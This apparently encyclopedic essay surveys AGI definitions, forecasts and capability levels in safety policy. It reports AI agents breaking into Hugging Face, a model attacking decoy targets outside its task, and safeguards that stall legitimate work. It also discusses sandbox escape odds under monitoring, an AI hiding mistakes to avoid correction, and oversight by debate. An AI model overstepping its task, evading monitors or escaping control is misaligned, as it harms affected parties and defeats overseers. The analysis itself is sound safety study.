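Forecasters may also answer a question's title and ignore its criteria. In an online discussion of whether AGI was likely by 2028, one participant admitted to reading only the poll question and using their own definition of AGI, roughly an AI that can do almost any intellectual task an average person can. After learning the weak question's criteria, they were "a lot more bullish". If many people forecast this way, the median combines forecasts of two different events in unknown proportions.

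Even people who use the same criteria can appear to disagree because they report different statistics. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the stronger question's criteria, and its 23 traders gave an expected date in 2036. An expected date is a mean, so a small chance that the event happens in the 2090s makes it years later but barely affects the median.

The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 relied on expert judgment instead of tests, requiring that "industry experts" agree. A commenter refused to bet on those terms because such experts are biased. Jensen Huang has announced AGI twice, which makes that refusal look sensible. Fixed tests have faults too, but bettors can read them beforehand.

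### Questions about work

Other forecasters define the milestone by the work AI can do. AI Impacts asks researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers. The questions were nearly identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so a change in the answers can't be due to a new definition.

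*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median forecast moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Respondents to the 2023 survey also forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the median was 2116.

The two answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of separate technical problems, while "every occupation" makes them imagine nurses, judges and priests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* rightly treats such framing effects as a serious weakness of expert surveys. It also warns that researchers who are optimistic about their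 field may be more likely to answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026. According to the blogger Jason Lee's summary in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?", 2026), the survey's definition requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

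The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Their median probability for that assumption was 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% only after 2050. People who quote the date often leave out the assumption, which makes AGI sound closer than the experts think.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts milestones in the automation of AI development. In April 2026 it was forecasting an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the people who write an AI company's code. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. AI reaches this milestone roughly when a company that had to choose would take AI researchers with no humans over the world's best human researchers with no AI. Lifland and colleagues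 expect this in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

A system could reach that milestone and still be narrow, since it only needs to excel at AI research. Their next milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. This is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

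One prominent forecast doesn't define AGI. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026, ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the report usually grades its own predictions the following year, and that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions, and if a chief executive's announcement of AGI is enough to fulfil it, it had already come true when Benaich published it.

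### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

| Milestone | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures, November 2026 | probably 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| General AI | Metaculus, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Machines do every task | AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2047 |
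| AGI | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines do every occupation | AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2116 |

The dates span almost ninety years, which may reflect differences in what people mean as well as in what they believe. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi complains that "different people are talking about different things". One rule helps separate the two kinds of difference. If one milestone includes everything that another requires, a consistent forecaster can't expect the first to arrive before the second.

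This applies to AI Futures and LEAP. An AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, as AI Futures requires, also outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of non-physical work, as LEAP requires. Anyone who gives the AI Futures milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028 must therefore give LEAP's at least the same chance, unless the AI would exceed LEAP's cost limit. The LEAP experts would presumably put the more demanding AI Futures milestone after 2050. Over twenty years of the difference between the forecasts is therefore disagreement about AI, which would remain if the two groups exchanged definitions.

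The effect of definitions is easier to isolate within one group of forecasters. On Metaculus, the stronger tests add a little over three years to the median forecast. A year earlier they added more than five and a half, so forecasters now expect a shorter gap between AI passing the easier tests and passing the harder ones. In the AI Impacts survey, replacing "task" with "occupation" added 69 years, but that reflects confusion more than any difference between the milestones.

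The effect of a definition also depends on how fast AI improves after meeting it. thezvi argues that a Superhuman AI Researcher could build better AI, which would quickly lead to Top-Expert-Dominating AI or superintelligence. If that is right, the milestones from there on will arrive close together and it hardly matters which one a forecaster picks, but if progress is slow, they could be decades apart. Forecasters who expect fast self-improvement have little need for precise definitions, but their readers may not share that expectation.

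New evidence can shift a forecast as much as a new definition. Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 with the definition unchanged. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues published their update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. thezvi also takes the possibility of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 seriously, but puts the chance below 50%.

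Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most past forecasts with criteria precise enough to be scored underestimated progress. As a member of the LEAP panel, Todd had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most of the panel's. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. This is a reason to suspect that LEAP's forecast of 2050 is too late even by LEAP's own definition.

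Naam argues instead, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the fast forecasts overestimate progress. He says benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. According to Naam, the length of the tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied.

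Both may be right, because they measure different things. Todd's clearest misses concern benchmark scores, and Metaculus's questions consist largely of tests that can be scored in a similar way. LEAP's question concerns 90% of non-physical work, most of which has no answer key, so Naam's evidence is more relevant to it. A forecaster could reasonably expect AI to pass the Metaculus tests early and take much longer to meet LEAP's standard, even if the same model eventually meets both.

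## The levels in AI safety arguments and policy

Forecasters ask when AI will reach a given level, while safety researchers and regulators ask what people can no longer rely on once it does and which precautions they should have taken by then. Levels help answer the second set of questions only if danger rises with them, and danger may depend less on general ability than on a few specific skills.

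### What operators can count on

The relative-ability scale, which runs from strictly infrahuman to optimal, comes with a list of consequences for safety.

| Level of the AI in a field | What its operators should assume |
|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | none of its tactics will surprise them |
| Infrahuman | a tactic may surprise them, but its overall performance won't |
| Par-human | they may lose any contest with it |
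| High-human | it will probably see the strategies that a person would see |
| Superhuman | they can't foresee all its strategies, and it may do things that no person can |
| Efficient | it sees every opportunity that they see |
| Strongly superhuman | it may act faster than they can react, or win from a very poor position |

Suppose the operators keep an AI in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. If the AI is strictly infrahuman at breaking into computers, they only have to close the ways out that they can think of. Once it is par-human, a sandbox that a skilled person could escape from won't reliably hold it. If the operators need the sandbox to stop the AI from escaping, something has arguably already gone wrong, because a well-designed AI wouldn't be trying to get out.

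The "efficient" level matters most when people reassure themselves that an AI won't think of something, such as hiding a mistake to avoid correction. If they can see that hiding the mistake would serve the AI's goal, an efficient AI can see it too. Whether it hides the mistake depends on its goal, which its level of ability doesn't determine.

The "optimal" level has no consequence of its own, but a known limit on performance can be reassuring. For example, nobody, however intelligent, can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe, though few real-world fields have such a low limit.

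An AI that is clearly worse than its operators can still beat them if it gets enough attempts. Suppose each attempt to escape has a 1% chance of success. After 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Now suppose the operators notice half of the failed attempts and shut the AI down the first time they notice one. Its chance of ever escaping falls to

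0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 2%

The AI is equally able in both cases, and the monitoring makes the difference.

### A level to plan for

Google DeepMind has used a level from its own grid to decide which dangers to prepare for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) addresses "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. Developers of most technologies can release a product in stages and fix problems as they appear. But when the first incident might be a catastrophe, researchers have to prepare before they have clear evidence of the dangers.

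They chose to plan for Exceptional AGI, the grid's level 4, where a system performs like the top 1% of skilled adults. They write that level 4 is only an illustration, because different harms require different capabilities and so the risks don't all emerge at one level.

The choice is most useful for showing what they have left for later. Their plans cover chatbots, agents, AI that does AI research much as people do, and systems whose concepts are somewhat beyond human understanding. They defer superintelligence, AI that edits its own weights (the numbers that make up a neural network), and "goal drift", in which a system learns so much while running that its goals change.

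Deferring these is reasonable only if researchers will have advance warning of them. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities won't increase sharply without a large increase in computing power or research effort. Even under this assumption, small advances could follow each other within weeks if AI speeds up research. Shah and colleagues expect that AI would then have to do more of the safety research.

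The case for deferring work on goal drift has already weakened. One reason Shah and colleagues gave was that models were poor at learning to learn, a skill the ARC-AGI benchmark was designed to test. GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on later versions of that benchmark. Shah and colleagues also argued that current architectures limit how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do. Solving puzzles doesn't show that a model's goals would change, but anyone who relied on their list of problems that can wait has reason to check it again.

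### Adding up autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to forbid some levels of AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, dated March 2025, he argues that superintelligence would be uncontrollable and that nobody should build full AGI until they can guarantee control over it.

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* objects to the phrase "human level" because people's abilities vary widely and an AI's abilities are uneven. It still uses a set of levels because they correspond to important changes in how AI affects society.

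| Type of AI | What it can do | Aguirre's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | excel at one task or family of tasks | Siri, chess programs, AlphaFold |
| Tool AI | extend people's abilities under guaranteed control | advanced coding assistants |
| General-purpose AI | adapt to many tasks, including some it wasn't trained for | GPT-4, MuZero |
| Human-competitive | perform at the average human level, sometimes better | o1, Claude 3.5 |
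| Expert-competitive | do most tasks at expert level, with limited autonomy | possibly o3 with tools, in some fields |
| Full AGI | do roughly all intellectual tasks at or above expert level, by itself | none |
| Superintelligence | outperform the combined expertise of humanity | none |

These terms describe different properties rather than successive levels. "Tool AI" refers to how much control people have, and "general-purpose" refers to breadth. Full AGI also includes autonomy, which Google DeepMind's researchers rate separately, and it is well above strong general AI. Aguirre says that no human has this kind of intelligence and that matching it would take a large group of top experts.

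His proposals depend on three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and GPT-4 was general but took few actions by itself. Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine all three, as people do, because such systems could replace people altogether. If we write a, g and i for the three properties, each equal to 1 if the system is strong in it and 0 if not, the regulatory tier is

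tier = a + g + i

with a further tier for anything that exceeds a limit on computation.

| Tier | Strong properties | Required before training | Required before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | one | nothing | depends on the risk and the use |
| 2 | two | registration | an approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | three | approval of a safety and security plan | a guaranteed limit on the risk, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
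| 4 | any, if over the limit | prohibited | prohibited |

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe. The limit on computation is 10²⁷ operations for training or 10²⁰ operations per second for running the system, and it would stay in force until an international agreement raised it.

Aguirre expects regulation to take years, so he would start with liability. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if nobody could prove the developers were at fault. They could escape this strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they can guarantee its safety. This would give companies a reason to build safer kinds of AI before regulation required it.

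But counting properties gives odd results. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in tier 1. He rates MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, so it would need registration and independent audits that GPT-4 wouldn't. Part of the problem is that MuZero is general only as a method. The formula would also put a superhuman game player and a superhuman designer of viruses in the same tier. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

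The computing limit is easier to enforce than a limit on ability, because only a few companies make the necessary chips. Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years developers could do with 10²⁷ operations what had once required almost a hundred times as many. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, or it would gradually allow the systems it was meant to prevent.

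*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* keeps an agent's autonomy, generality and other dimensions separate in a profile instead of adding them together, so that a regulator can match a particular safeguard to a particular property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that a single standard for very different agents would burden some needlessly and leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. Their profiles give regulators more information, but are harder to turn into a rule that a company can check before it starts training.

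### Four phases of AGI

A proposal meant for decision-makers without technical training divides AGI into four phases. Below-human AGI attempts many tasks but usually does them worse than people, and its dangers include biased answers, fraud and disinformation. Human-level AGI can do a wide range of people's work, which could put people out of work and concentrate power among the systems' owners. Moderately superhuman AGI regularly does things that no person could have done, and people might lose control of it. Superintelligent AGI would win any struggle for power against humanity.

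The first phase is close to weak general AI, and the second to strong general AI. The scheme explains why people who worry about AI often fail to address each other's concerns. Someone who expects progress to stop in the first phase will worry about bias and false information, while someone who expects the third phase to be short will want to solve alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) before that phase begins.

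However, the last phase doesn't belong on a scale of ability. If superintelligence is defined as AI that could overpower humanity, then it is true by definition that superintelligence could do so, and the question is which abilities would be enough. The answer also depends on the world outside the system. If governments secured their power grids and laboratories better, the same model might drop from the fourth phase to the third without losing any ability.

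### Is human level the wrong threshold?

"Human level" is a useful rough guide when AI is far from matching people, but it is too imprecise when AI is close. Now that AI matches people at many tasks, critics of the phrase want safety researchers to name the ability that makes a system dangerous and ask whether AI will gain that ability before or after it matches people generally.

A gap in an AI system's abilities is reassuring only if the system would need the missing ability to cause harm. Programs can win at the strategy game StarCraft without feelings or any deep understanding of human life, and a system might win a real conflict without them too. It can also be hard to tell which abilities a task requires, because machines may do it differently from people. The first chess programs to beat the best grandmasters probably judged positions less well than their opponents, but made up for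 it by searching far more moves. Go programs that beat the world's best players had a flaw that much weaker players could exploit once they knew about it. Before those victories, an expert might have said that no program with such a flaw could beat a top player.

Dangerous abilities may therefore appear before an AI reaches human level overall. A system could learn to hack before it could run a shop, or could understand that its developers are testing it. An AI that could do 80% of jobs might disrupt society as much as one that could do them all.

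Some dangers don't require general parity with humans, while others may come later because parity alone isn't enough to cause them. For example, a single AI that is exactly as good as a human researcher speeds up research no more than one additional researcher would. It could do more if it ran faster or in many copies, but those advantages depend on hardware and cost.

Measurement is still difficult when several thresholds replace one, because somebody has to choose the tests, the conditions and the required success rate for each ability. But the questions are narrower. A tester can find out whether a model can break into a given computer system without first deciding what intelligence is.

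### Thresholds for one field at a time

AI companies already use such thresholds. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates each model's dangerous capabilities separately in several fields. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. A program that could do nothing except hack would qualify, because neither ability requires skill in other fields.

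In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at this level, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached it. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one level lower, at High. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra with protections against harmful cyber actions that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger.

The other ratings show why one overall level would be a poor substitute for separate ones. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for approved security professionals, came out in November. It is rated Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*. An average of the three would hide the rating that led OpenAI to restrict access. A Critical rating still leaves room for improvement, since the model solved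 none of the 15 hardest cases in one security test.

Anthropic also has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. At Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues describe how testers can work out how a malicious user could cause severe harm, decide which capability the user would need from a model, and link that capability to a score on a set of tasks. Shah and colleagues call for safeguards against misuse when a model has the capability. So although Google DeepMind published a general grid of AI levels, it doesn't use the grid to decide when a model needs these safeguards.

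This agrees with a suggestion in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019). Nobody knows which technical approach will produce AGI, so policymakers who want to regulate it should probably define it by its capabilities rather than by how it works.

When a model is general, a threshold set for one field can affect users in every field. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, including work unrelated to security. Safeguards on a program built only for hacking would not interrupt unrelated work such as accounting.

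A capability threshold also doesn't separate safe models from dangerous ones. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, and no earlier model had been rated Critical, so the agents used models that OpenAI had rated lower or not yet rated.

How a model behaves matters as well as what it can do. Atom Heart Magazine describes a test in which OpenAI placed decoy targets outside the assigned task. Without explicit safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 49.5% of cases, while GPT-6 Cyber, which has the higher cyber rating, did so in 0.07%. A different test might rank the two differently, and GPT-6 Cyber would be the more dangerous model if a criminal got past its safeguards.

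OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage from training to public release, in which reviewers ask whether the protections are sufficient for both the model's capabilities and its access. OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. These measures treat danger as a product of a model's ability, behaviour and opportunity, whereas a capability level measures only ability.

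### Dangers that no single ability explains

Thresholds for particular fields cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. This is less of a problem for narrow AI. As Aguirre points out, a chess program may make moves that nobody could predict, but it won't do anything except play chess. A general system may turn out to have unexpected kinds of abilities, as GPT-4 did when it developed some that its developers hadn't intended. Generality is therefore a reason for caution even when a model has passed every test for known dangers.

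Oversight is a second reason. Shah and colleagues ask us to imagine a person trying to judge whether a move by AlphaGo is good. The person can't, but this matters little because the move affects only the game. If a system surpassed its supervisors in law, medicine and programming, they would have the same difficulty judging decisions that affect people's lives, and they couldn't rely on a field in which they still knew more than the system.

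As one remedy, Shah and colleagues propose having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. If one copy hides a subtle error, the other should find and explain it. They expect such methods to work on systems moderately more capable than their overseers, though perhaps not on superintelligence. They also note that people may have systematic biases even on fairly simple questions, which would mislead the judge however good the explanations were.

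Automated research depends on breadth too, because people slow the process down wherever they are still needed. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

An AI that does 80% of the work a hundred times faster makes research as a whole only 4.8 times faster, while one that does 99% of the work at that speed makes it about 50 times faster. Much of the danger that progress will outpace safety work therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which a test of the AI's best research skill would not measure.

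General parity still isn't the right threshold. An AI system that does AI research has to be good at nearly everything the research involves, but it doesn't need to be able to teach children or sell houses. OpenAI's rating for self-improvement treats AI research as its own field, which seems sensible as long as the tests cover the whole job.

The gradual replacement of people is harder to handle in this way. Suppose companies and governments hand hiring, then accounting, then planning to AI systems, and each system does its job well. None of them comes near a threshold for hacking or weapons, yet after enough such decisions, people might no longer understand their own institutions well enough to take back control. Shah and colleagues classify this as a structural risk, which needs new norms and institutions as well as technical work, and exclude it from their plans. To detect this risk early,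 a regulator would have to track how many kinds of work people could still take over if they had to.
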